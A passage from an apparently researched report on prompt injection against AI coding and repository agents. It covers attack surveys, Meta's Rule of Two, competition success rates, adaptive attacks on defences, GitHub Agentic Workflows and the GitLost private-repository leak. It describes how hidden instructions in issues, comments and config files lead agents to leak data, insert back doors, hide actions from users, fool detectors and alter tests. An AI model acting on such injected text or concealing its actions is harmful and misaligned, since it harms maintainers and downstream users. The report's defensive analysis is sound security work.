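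Nakibly and Babo prefer to record approvals with a label or check result that only maintainers can set. This works as long as no agent that reads strangers' text can set it. Projects that use markers for approvals should therefore treat an agent's permission to comment as permission to approve, whether or not its settings allow it to commit code.

### Whether rarity weakens the case for isolation

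Together, the surveys found hundreds of exposed workflows and very few attacks. These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted per workflow, Nakibly and Babo counted per item, and most of the 142.7 million items were in projects with no agent to attack. But a maintainer might reasonably ask why anyone should rebuild a working system to prevent attacks that occur once in 3.3 million items.

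This objection is fair for a small project with few users. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in only 21 repositories, not counting those of the account that planted requests in its own repositories. They also found no sign of a rising trend. Without that account's eleven issues, the complete collection contains four attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September, while the number of new items grew by 55%.

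The average is a poor guide to prominent projects, however. The Gemini CLI repository received four of the attacks between March and August, and agent-framework received three in July. Their maintainers can expect an attack every few months, and these counts include only the attacks that Nakibly and Babo could see.

The census does not count attacks in visible text. It would therefore have missed the Cline compromise, the best-documented case of an injection that probably led to an unauthorised release, because the hostile request was in an issue's title. It would also have missed Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, which used a pull request's title, as well as instructions in source code, commit messages and configuration files.

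Nobody knows how many visible attacks there are. The failed keyword search found 123 candidates in a month, of which at most seven could have been real injections, so it is unlikely that there are many crude visible attacks. But a keyword search would probably miss a polite request to install a package, which was all that Khan needed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it searched web pages for known patterns, and it describes its count as a lower bound. Nakibly and Babo put that count at roughly 13 injections per million pages, close to their own 16 hidden messages per million items, but the two figures cover such different kinds of text that the similarity probably means little.

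The expected loss depends on how much damage a successful attack does, as well as on how often attacks occur. If an agent can only choose labels, a successful attack will waste a few minutes of someone's time. If it can reach the credentials for a release, one success may affect every user, and the attacker can try again freely after each failure. The rarity of attacks is therefore a reasonable excuse for leaving an agent as it is only when the agent can do little damage.

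The rarity of attacks affects which kind of isolation to choose. At the rate Nakibly and Babo observed, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 100,000 would still raise about 33 false alarms for each real attack. Maintainers would soon stop reading the alerts. Their stronger model did about as badly, since only 32 of the 1,019 items it labelled as attacks were real. Measures that limit what the agent can do, such as removing its shell or checking its answer against a fixed list, don't have to recognise an attack, so they work equally well however rare attacks are.

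## The Agents Rule of Two and how far models resist injection

A maintainer who would rather limit an agent than try to recognise attacks has to decide which powers the agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule for this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
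- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering anything outside the model, such as a file, a label or a database record. A session covers a single context window, so an agent that starts again with an empty context begins a new session.

Meta wants developers to follow the rule "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not act on its own. At a minimum, it should be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

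Meta gives the example of a bot that manages someone's email. A spam message tells the bot to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. This works only if the bot reads mail from strangers, can open the inbox and can send messages. The developer can let in only mail from trusted senders, run the bot where there is no real private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the bot sends it. With either of the last two measures, the spam may still mislead the model, but the theft fails.

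### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had warned about a similar combination four months earlier. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can trick it into finding private data and sending it out.

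One of his examples is GitHub's connector for language models, which could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. An outsider could therefore write an issue that made a model copy private information into a pull request. Guan later used attacks with the same structure to steal credentials from review and coding agents.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an attacker can put a back door in a program without having the agent send anything out. Meta therefore broadened external communication to include changes of state, and private data to include sensitive systems. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers other harm an agent can do with its tools. The addition is essential for repositories because an agent that holds no secrets and commits to a public project would not count as a risk under the trifecta,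 even if it followed every stranger's instructions.

### Three repository agents under the rule

The table applies the rule to a labeller, a reviewer and an agent that commits fixes.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive systems or data | Changes state or communicates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels new issues | Yes, strangers' issues | No, if it cannot reach secrets or other workflows | Yes, it applies labels | May run unsupervised |
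| Reviews pull requests and comments | Yes, the proposed change | Yes, if it can reach secrets or the project merges on its verdict | Yes, it posts comments | Remove the sensitive access or supervise it |
| Commits fixes for outsiders' issues | Yes, strangers' issues | Yes, the repository itself | Yes, it commits | Supervise it or take away one property |

The labeller satisfies the rule only if the middle column is really empty. Cline's triage agent had two of the three properties if maintainers counted only its token, but all three if they also counted its API key and the shared cache. The rule gives the right answer only when maintainers count an agent's effective permissions, and it includes no method for finding them.

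Even a simple labeller can fail this test, because the job needs a key to call a paid model. Unless the harness keeps that key away from the agent's tools, the agent can access private data.

Meta's diagram for the rule lists source code as sensitive data. This makes sense for a company's private code, but anyone can already read a public project's code. The main concern is the credentials in the reviewer's job. Claude Code Security Review had access to them when Guan attacked it, so it had all three properties.

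A reviewing agent without credentials can still mislead people. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of injection, which the Rule of Two does not address. Leaving these out seems fair unless the project merges whatever the agent approves. In that case, the agent can affect a sensitive system, the main branch, through its approvals.

The committing agent has all three properties by design. Controlling what it reads is one way to bring it within the rule. Meta describes a hypothetical coding agent that changes a company's production systems. Its developers filter everything it reads by author, and people review material the filter wrongly excludes. This could work in a company because it knows its employees. In an open project, outsiders have written many of the files in the main branch, so a strict filter would hide much of the program from the agent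 that has to repair it. The filter would also need to reject files of unknown origin, such as the AGENTS.md that a malicious library wrote during the build in NVIDIA's demonstration.

The alternative is to leave the stranger's issue in the context and limit what the agent can do. The agent can work on an isolated copy without secrets, or produce a patch it cannot apply. In either case, a person or another system decides whether the change reaches the project.

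### Willison's objection

Meta's original diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe". On further thought, Willison objected to this label for untrusted input combined with the ability to change state, because that pair can do harm without access to private data or systems. He also recognized that an exception would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the middle property includes any sensitive system, even one that is not private. In a comment Willison reproduces, he explains that an agent without this property may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter for its user's security. His example is an agent that runs in a tight sandbox or is isolated from production. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

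The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what "sensitive" means. If only private data counts, the agent from the earlier example, which commits to a public repository and holds no secrets, has just two of the three properties and satisfies the rule, although a stranger might get it to commit a back door. Ayzenberg counts the repository as a sensitive system because people run the code in it, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. His reading is better for software projects.

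The Rule of Two also implies, though Meta doesn't spell this out, that an agent with permission to commit to a project people rely on may not read untrusted text without a reliable check. Commit permission already gives the agent two of the properties that the rule limits, since the agent can both reach a sensitive system and change it. This restriction is close to the rule David C repeats, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads.

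An agent without commit rights can still have all three properties if it reads untrusted text, has access to a secret key, and can post public comments. Commit rights to a widely used project justify strict isolation, but an agent without them may need it too. In an experimental repository that nobody else uses, commit rights might matter less than a valuable API key in the same job.

### Text that outlives a session

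Because the rule applies to one session at a time, maintainers could follow it and still fail to stop an attack that spans two. In Meged's attack on the Codex workflow, starting the second run with an empty context did not help, because the hostile AGENTS.md from the first run was still in the folder. To prevent this, maintainers would have to treat anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's text as untrusted in later sessions until someone has checked it.

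Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The aim is to prevent hostile text from causing harm through the agent's sensitive access. A coding agent that made this switch would also have to lose its commit rights, because a commit can add a back door to the project or leak a stolen key.

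The other way to let one agent have all three properties is to supervise it, which software projects can already do by reviewing pull requests. Review works only if nothing from the agent's branch runs with the project's credentials before approval, and Copilot's earlier design was weak on this point. The reviewer must also examine the change with some care. Meta warns that a person may confirm an action blindly, and hopes that oversight agents can eventually take over some approvals. However, an oversight agent that reads the same hostile text may also be manipulated, as reviews were in *GitInject*.

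### A public competition against thirteen models

Meta intends the rule to last only until models or detectors can reliably resist injection. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition to test how well models do this, with support from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid.

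Each participant wrote text for a fixed place in material the agent would read. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, some of them working in copies of real open-source projects. In these scenarios, the hostile text went into places such as code comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions. One type of attack tried to make an agent insert a back door while it was fixing a bug. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

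Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.51%) than against agents that operate a computer screen (3.13%) or agents that use other tools (4.82%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training, because they came from real transcripts.

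A persistent attacker can succeed even against a model that resists nearly every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, but often revealed it in their final answer. That helps a maintainer who has yet to approve the change, but it may come too late if the agent has already committed the code and a workflow has run it. The attacks counted as successful are the ones that a maintainer would miss when supervising an agent by reading its summaries.

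Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their extra filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Attackers can have a similar advantage against public repositories, where the workflow file usually shows the prompt and the agent's tools. Some of the attackers that Nakibly and Babo found had evidently read this file.

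When a workflow is public, an attacker can also test issue titles on a copy of the repository, as Khan did, until one works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The attacker would then need to make only one attempt on the real repository, and its chance of success might be closer to one half than to 0.5%. This estimate is rough because the competition repeated attacks in an identical setting, while a live repository changes all the time.

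Attacks also carry over from one model to another. The follow-up test's 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore start with an attack that has worked elsewhere, without knowing which model the project uses.

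### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Projects can also add protections around a model, such as filters or special prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

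The difference lay in how they attacked. Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of attacks, many written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that propose an attack, score the result and write new attacks based on the best attempts. They also ran a competition with over 500 people, who defeated the defences in every scenario.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks part of the text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search raised the rates above 95% for both. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step before the user's task, much as Khan's issue titles did.

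Filters and special training held up little better. In the chart Willison describes, automated attacks got past four filtering models in 71% to 94% of cases, with the highest rate against Meta's Prompt Guard. Meta recommends it as a complement to the Rule of Two, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the filter as a reason to give an agent the third property.

This study dates from October 2025 and does not measure today's models. It tested defences that researchers had added to older models, and developers may since have trained newer ones against similar attacks. It also gave the attackers as much computing power as they needed. Its results still show that a model or filter that stops every attack on a fixed list may fail against an attack written specifically for it. The two models that resisted every injection in *GitInject* may fail in the same way.

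### Success rates in system cards

Developers now report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents published with new models. Some of these tests allow repeated attempts, so their results are more useful than a single percentage. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for two earlier Claude models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The tests differ, so only the last three rows of the table are directly comparable.

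| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
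| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | not given | 20.0% within 15 |

Repeated attempts raise the risk a great deal, though less than they would if attempts were independent. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some scenarios presumably resist almost every attack, while others fail after a few attempts. A maintainer can't tell from the average which kind their own workflow resembles.

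The 0% injection success rate in constrained coding is the most encouraging figure for repository agents. When the same model operated a screen, injections succeeded in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. A coding agent in a narrow environment is evidently much harder to mislead than one that handles arbitrary pages, so restricting the environment may both improve the model's resistance and limit the damage.

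A model that resists injection well in one setting may not do so in another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards, apparently for the same test, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

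A model's resistance to injection also depends on how the text reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. A repository agent receives most of its untrusted text through tools and external content, so the success rate for those attacks is the more relevant one for maintainers.

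### Whether better models will make isolation unnecessary

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was a year ago. Nakibly and Babo found four hidden attacks in the Gemini CLI repository in six months, or about eight a year. If each attack had a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for single attempts on Claude Opus 5, such a project could expect one success in roughly sixty years. Other defences should lower the rate further. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate falls to "~0" when developers combine the model with detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

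Isolation, on the other hand, is certain to hinder everyday work. Most of the defences in *GitInject* prevented at least one of five ordinary tasks, and sandboxes have bugs too. Strangers can also deceive human maintainers, yet no project forbids its maintainers from reading issues. Meta itself expects the rule to stop applying once models become reliable, and one could argue that the best models have nearly reached that point in coding work.

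The sixty-year estimate, however, assumes that attackers will keep posting untested attacks at the present rate. An attacker who wants a popular project's publishing credentials can test attacks on a copy of the project and post only those that work. Attackers can also try many projects. If the 0.2% rate applied to all 440 repositories that Wang and colleagues found exposed, one attempt on each would produce about one success. Many of those projects use weaker models, and even against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts ten times as often as against Claude Opus 5.

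The comparison with human maintainers also favours isolation. An attacker can try thousands of messages on a private copy of an agent and send the best one to the real agent, which isn't possible with a person. Many projects also limit even trusted maintainers by requiring a second person to review their changes before merging.

How reliable a model must be depends on what happens when it fails. For a labeller without access to secrets, a failure rate of 0.2% is probably already good enough, because someone can correct a wrong label in seconds. An agent that can publish code to millions of users needs a much lower rate, even against attackers who have prepared for its specific model and workflow. Willison points out that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where attackers keep looking for the remaining 5%. Better models are the main hope against manipulated reviews,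 since restrictions on tools do not prevent them.

No published result establishes that kind of reliability for agents that commit code. The most convincing evidence would be a test in which outsiders attack a complete workflow for weeks, adapt their methods, and report how many campaigns succeeded rather than how many attempts. A model that withstood this might justify looser rules for some agents that commit code. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A project that gives an agent commit rights today should therefore expect Meta's condition to remain unmet for some time.

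## GitHub Agentic Workflows: the agent proposes and a separate job writes

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow injected instructions, whereas Meta's rule is meant to last only until models reliably refuse them. The product runs a coding agent inside a GitHub workflow, but by default the agent cannot write to GitHub. It can only save proposals, which a separate job with its own credentials checks and carries out. This is called a staged write.

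A maintainer describes the task in plain English in a Markdown file. Settings at the top of the file determine what starts the workflow, which tools the agent gets and which changes it may propose. The maintainer also chooses the agent, such as Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. A compiler then turns the file into an ordinary GitHub workflow.

SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* dates the first release to February 2026. GitHub (2026) opened a public preview on 11 June. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the product became available to every repository on github.com on 28 October. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, contains the detailed rules for staged writes and covers version 1.8.0 and later. GitHub still warns in the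 project's README that things can go wrong even under careful supervision, and that people use the product at their own risk.

### A threat model with a hostile agent

In an ordinary GitHub workflow, all the steps of a job run on the same machine with the same level of trust. Secrets are stored in environment variables and files that any process in the job can read. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this suits conventional automation but becomes dangerous with an agent. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the permitted ones.

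The design has three layers. The lowest, which GitHub calls the substrate, is the virtual machine and the containers on it. A program in a container sees only the files and connections it has been given. The agent runs in one container, and trusted software runs in three others: a firewall, a proxy for requests to the model, and a gateway to the agent's tools. The operating system enforces the boundaries between containers, so these should hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code in the agent's container.

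The configuration layer determines which components exist, which sites they can reach and which container receives which credential. By default, the compiler rejects a workflow that gives the agent's job write permissions or uses a wildcard to allow connections to a whole group of sites. The planning layer, which includes staged writes, divides the run into stages and determines what each stage may pass to the next.

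A flaw in the container software or the operating system could undermine all three layers. The configuration layer also fails when a maintainer grants too much access, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the planning layer does not protect against badly allocated permissions.

GitHub also excludes covert channels, which carry information through something that nobody meant for communication, such as the download counters Meged used.

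### One run, from trigger to write

The first job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a permitted role. If the maintainers admit only trusted people, a run triggered by a stranger ends here.

A second job cleans the text of the issue, comment or pull request that started the run. It disables mentions of other users, replaces links to unapproved sites with a placeholder and cuts off very long texts. This blocks several tricks but doesn't change what the text means. The job also turns the angle brackets around HTML comments into parentheses, so the agent still reads the hidden words. Nakibly and Babo's results suggest that deleting the comments would be better.

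The agent can also fetch other issues and comments through the gateway, which filters them by author. By default, the gateway in public repositories passes on only what owners, members and collaborators wrote. A trusted reviewer can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label. A triage workflow that has to read every new issue needs a looser filter, which protects it much less.

The agent has a read-only token for the repository. Its requests to the model pass through the proxy, which adds the API key, and its other internet traffic must pass through the firewall, which allows only listed sites. The agent also needs compilers and other programs to test code, so from inside the container it can see much of the host machine's file system, mostly read-only, with selected parts hidden. Installing everything again inside the container would have duplicated existing setup and required the firewall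 to allow more sites. GitHub acknowledges that sharing the host's files involves a tradeoff between security and usefulness.

When the agent wants to comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the request in a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet. After the agent finishes, the workflow masks any secrets it recognises in the saved files, and another model looks for signs of an attack.

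A separate job then carries out the requests. It has only the permissions needed for its kind of change, such as `issues: write` for a label, or `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` for a pull request. It rejects kinds of change that the maintainers have not allowed, limits how many changes a run can make (for example, three pull requests), and cleans the proposed text.

By default, the job applies a change only to the issue or pull request that started the run. Google's sample triage workflow lacked this check. Maintainers can let the agent choose the target, but only through explicit configuration.

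### When the agent obeys injected text

The protections differ in how much they depend on the model. The table assumes that an injection has already succeeded.

| Measure | What still holds | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Role check | People without a permitted role cannot start the agent | Hostile text can wait for a trusted person to start a run |
| Filter by author | The gateway withholds other text by untrusted authors | Instructions can come from approved issues, merged files or test output |
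| Read-only token | The agent cannot push, comment or label directly | It can read everything the token covers |
| Credentials outside the container | The agent cannot publish a key it has never had | It can use the key through the proxy or gateway |
| Firewall | The agent cannot connect to unlisted sites | It can misuse permitted sites |
| Staged writes | Only permitted kinds of change reach GitHub, in limited numbers | A permitted change can have harmful content |
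| Model-based detection | Nothing is certain | The attacker may deceive the detector too |

Keeping credentials outside the container may be the most valuable measure here. An agent that has never held a credential cannot post one, so this closes the route that Guan demonstrated, which a firewall could not do. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack or blocking the right command.

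The proxy prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. GitHub warns that the proxy cannot distinguish the agent's requests from those of other code running in the same container. An attacker who gets code to run there could use the model at the project's expense, but only while the job lasts. Spending limits cap that expense, and GitHub lists the defaults on the project's home page as 1,000 credits ($10) per run and 5,000 credits ($50) per workflow per day. The page also shows an example in which six runs of a triage workflow cost $2.57 in total.

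The gateway likewise uses its GitHub credential to fetch whatever the agent requests within the configured restrictions, which makes it a deputy in Hardy's sense. If the credential grants more access than the task requires, the agent can use that extra access without seeing the credential.

Masking saved files is a much weaker protection because it looks for exact copies of known secrets and would miss one that the agent had written in a different form. It can catch an accidental leak, but it does not justify giving an agent a secret.

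Some agents also keep notes in a cache between runs. The Cline compromise raises the concern that a run exposed to strangers could leave instructions for a more trusted one. The specification addresses this by storing notes separately for each level of trust, but a later run at the same level can still read them. In the job order given in *Security Architecture*, the agent's job saves its cache before the detector starts, so a run that the detector blocks might still influence the next one.

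These protections depend on maintainers using the staged route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who adds a job that runs a script on the agent's answer may recreate the Prompt-to-Script weakness that Wang and colleagues found in hundreds of workflows. Knowing that a project uses Agentic Workflows is therefore not enough to judge its agent's effective permissions.

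### A bug report with an extra request

Suppose a stranger reports that a web application crashes when a visitor uploads a file with an accented name. The report also says that the check on file types is outdated and should accept more formats, a change that would let an attacker upload a program. The project's bug-fixing workflow allows the agent to propose one pull request per run.

A maintainer reproduces the crash and labels the issue to let the agent read it. As with Copilot's assignments, the label is useful only if it applies to the version of the issue the maintainer saw.

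The agent edits a copy of the code, runs the tests and saves a patch with a title and description for the pull request. Suppose it follows every instruction in the bug report, so the patch fixes the crash but also weakens the upload check. The agent still cannot merge this patch into the main branch, publish a release or open ten more pull requests to wear down the reviewers.

The maintainers can limit the patch's size and add a conventional scanner that looks for known kinds of vulnerable code. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) also mentions a `protected-files` setting, with a policy and a list of exceptions, which a project could use for workflow files and agent configuration. But the upload check is in an ordinary source file, which a bug fix would be expected to change, and the scanner may have no rule for it. If the detecting model doesn't flag the change either, the separate job creates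 a branch and opens the pull request.

The branch also needs care, because Copilot's branches could once expose a project's secrets before a merge. GitHub reduces this risk by not starting further workflows when a push uses the automatic token. Maintainers who use a different credential so that their tests start automatically need to run those tests without secrets.

The human reviewer still has to notice that only one of the patch's two changes repairs the crash. The agent wrote the description and may have left out the weaker check, so the reviewer should check whether each change is needed to fix the reported problem. A new dependency or a changed test deserves particular attention, since an agent can make a bad patch pass by altering the test that would have failed.

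In the specification, GitHub acknowledges that an agent acting within its limits may still propose content that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. It also criticises manual approval for creating bottlenecks and defeating the purpose of automation. That criticism is fair for labels, which someone can correct in seconds, but for code the design still depends on a person approving the pull request before it is merged.

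Reviewers also have more of this work than they had a few months ago. Agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report as cited in The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. A project that relies on review should therefore probably limit the agent to the number of changes its maintainers can read carefully, which may be far fewer than the agent can produce.

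### Using a model to detect attacks

The detector is a second model that reads the proposed changes, the patch and the original task. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes its output as three yes-or-no judgements, with reasons, on whether there was an injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch. The workflow stops before anything is written if any answer is yes or if the detector fails. GitHub's home page now says that each project configures whether findings lead to blocking or review, so a warning may not always prevent the write.

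A separate detector has some advantages. It has no write permission, so deceiving it does not by itself give an attacker any new power. It reads the saved proposals instead of the live repository, which should make it harder to influence through a configuration file in the working folder. It also has only one job, whereas the agent must follow some instructions while resisting others.

By default, the detector uses the same kind of model as the agent, so an attack that misled the agent may exploit a weakness they share. Suppose an agent obeys 2% of attacks and a detector misses 10%. If their failures were independent, 0.2% of attacks would get past both. But if the detector missed half of the attacks that misled the agent, 1% would.

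Maintainers can choose another company's model for the detector. This should reduce the overlap but probably won't eliminate it, since attacks in Gray Swan's competition often carried over from one model to another.

The detector also reads text the attacker may have shaped. An injected agent can write a comment or pull request description that reassures the detector, much as the hostile CLAUDE.md in *GitInject* reassured a reviewer. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks could get past most of the filtering models they tried. In a public repository, an attacker can read any extra instructions for the detector in the workflow file and test attacks on a copy.

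Detecting malicious patches is hard even when nobody has manipulated the detector. It may easily identify a patch that sends passwords to an unknown server, but the weaker upload check looks like many legitimate changes. Judging that change requires knowing what the application does with the files and which formats its maintainers intended to allow. *Threat Detection* gives no figures for how many attacks the detector catches or how often it blocks harmless work.

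False alarms also create pressure to weaken the check. When a detector keeps blocking legitimate work, GitHub suggests a narrower prompt or temporarily switching detection off as a test. When large patches take too long to analyze, its suggestions include shortening the content first. This could leave harmful lines unread, and an attacker could make a patch long to cause this. It would be safer to reject the patch or ask for smaller ones, which GitHub also suggests.

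Maintainers can run conventional scanners alongside the model or instead of it. An explanation in the text won't change a credential scanner's result, but the scanner finds only the patterns it is set to match. Both kinds of check are worth having because they may miss different attacks. A project should still choose its permitted writes as if the detector might miss everything.

### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

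In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows that it named GitLost. An outsider posted an issue in a public repository, and the agent copied the contents of a private repository into a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a single issue was enough.

According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. A stranger normally can't assign issues, so a maintainer or an automatic rule would have had to assign it. The agent then read the instructions in the issue, fetched the private material and proposed a comment containing it.

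The workflow's read access made this possible. GitHub's automatic token covers only the repository in which the workflow runs, so the organisation must have given the agent a credential that also covered private repositories. An organisation can have good reasons to do this, such as letting an agent check how another team's software behaves before it answers a question. But any outsider whose text the agent read could then try to influence how it used that access.

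The leak follows the same pattern as the 2025 attack on GitHub's connector. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes that attack to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. Agentic Workflows added a separate write job, but the job could not prevent the leak because posting a comment was part of the agent's task.

Most of the protections would not have been triggered. The agent had permission to read the private files, and it proposed one comment, which is a permitted kind of change and well within any sensible limit. Private code may contain no credentials, and nothing in its wording shows that it is private. The detector could have stopped the comment only if it had information showing where the text came from and that the public should not see it.

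Staged writes limit which changes an agent can make and how many. They prevent it from pushing a commit, editing other people's issues or publishing a release, unless the maintainers have permitted these changes. They do not ensure that the content of a permitted change is correct, and they do little to keep secret what the agent has read, since a single comment can reveal a private file.

GitHub says on its home page that its six security layers prevent agents from leaking private data, which the diagram beside the claim defines as secrets and credentials. By that definition, the claim is reasonable for a workflow with default settings. An organisation that also regards its source code as private has to restrict the agent's read access on its own.

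Accounts of GitLost differ on what was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* calls it a critical vulnerability in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported at the time that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it.

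An organisation can prevent this particular leak by giving the agent a credential that covers only the public repository, even though no patch can guarantee that the model will ignore a hostile issue. If the agent needs private code, the organisation can make it write only to a private place, where a person decides what to publish. But then the agent can no longer use private material to answer outsiders directly.

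Misconfiguration is therefore a fair description of the immediate cause, but GitHub could make the mistake harder to make. *Under the hood* announced controls that would depend on whether a repository is public or private and on an author's role. The October specification includes settings for repositories and trusted users that restrict what an agent may read. These settings help organisations that know they need them. The compiler already rejects write permissions, and it could also warn when a workflow reads strangers' text, holds an additional GitHub credential and can post in public. The compiler might not be able to determine which repositories the credential covers, but the warning would prompt a maintainer to check.

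## CapScope and CaMeL: limiting what injected text can authorise

GitHub's staged writes restrict which changes leave an agent's run. Two research designs, CapScope and CaMeL, also restrict each tool call during the run. In both, an agent may use the text it reads as information, but it gains no permissions from that text. If a stranger reports in an issue that a bug is in the upload code, the agent may look there. If the stranger asks for a change to the release workflow, the model may try to make it, but ordinary software blocks the attempt because the maintainer's own request did not call for that change.

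This approach doesn't depend on detecting whether an injection has fooled the model. An injection fails if the attacker wants an action outside the agent's permissions. But the approach offers no protection against harmful actions within those permissions, which matters a great deal for an agent permitted to write code.

### How CapScope issues and checks permissions

In most coding agents, the harness carries out any tool call that the sandbox allows, so an agent can change a file just by naming it. Bouras and colleagues call this ambient authority. Their design, CapScope, instead gives each agent a store of capabilities outside the model's context, where no text can alter it.

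A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect *e* is read, write or execute, and *φ* is a test that the arguments of a tool call must pass. For reading and writing, the harness resolves any links and then checks that the file lies in a given folder. For execution, the harness splits a compound command into its parts and compares the program and arguments of each part with a list. Permission to run the test program `pytest` therefore doesn't extend to a second command that an attacker attaches to it.

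Bouras and colleagues derive all of the agent's authority from inputs they trust, chiefly the developer's request. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call uses this request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a permission ceiling for the whole task. The harness then freezes the ceiling, so nothing the agent reads later can raise it.

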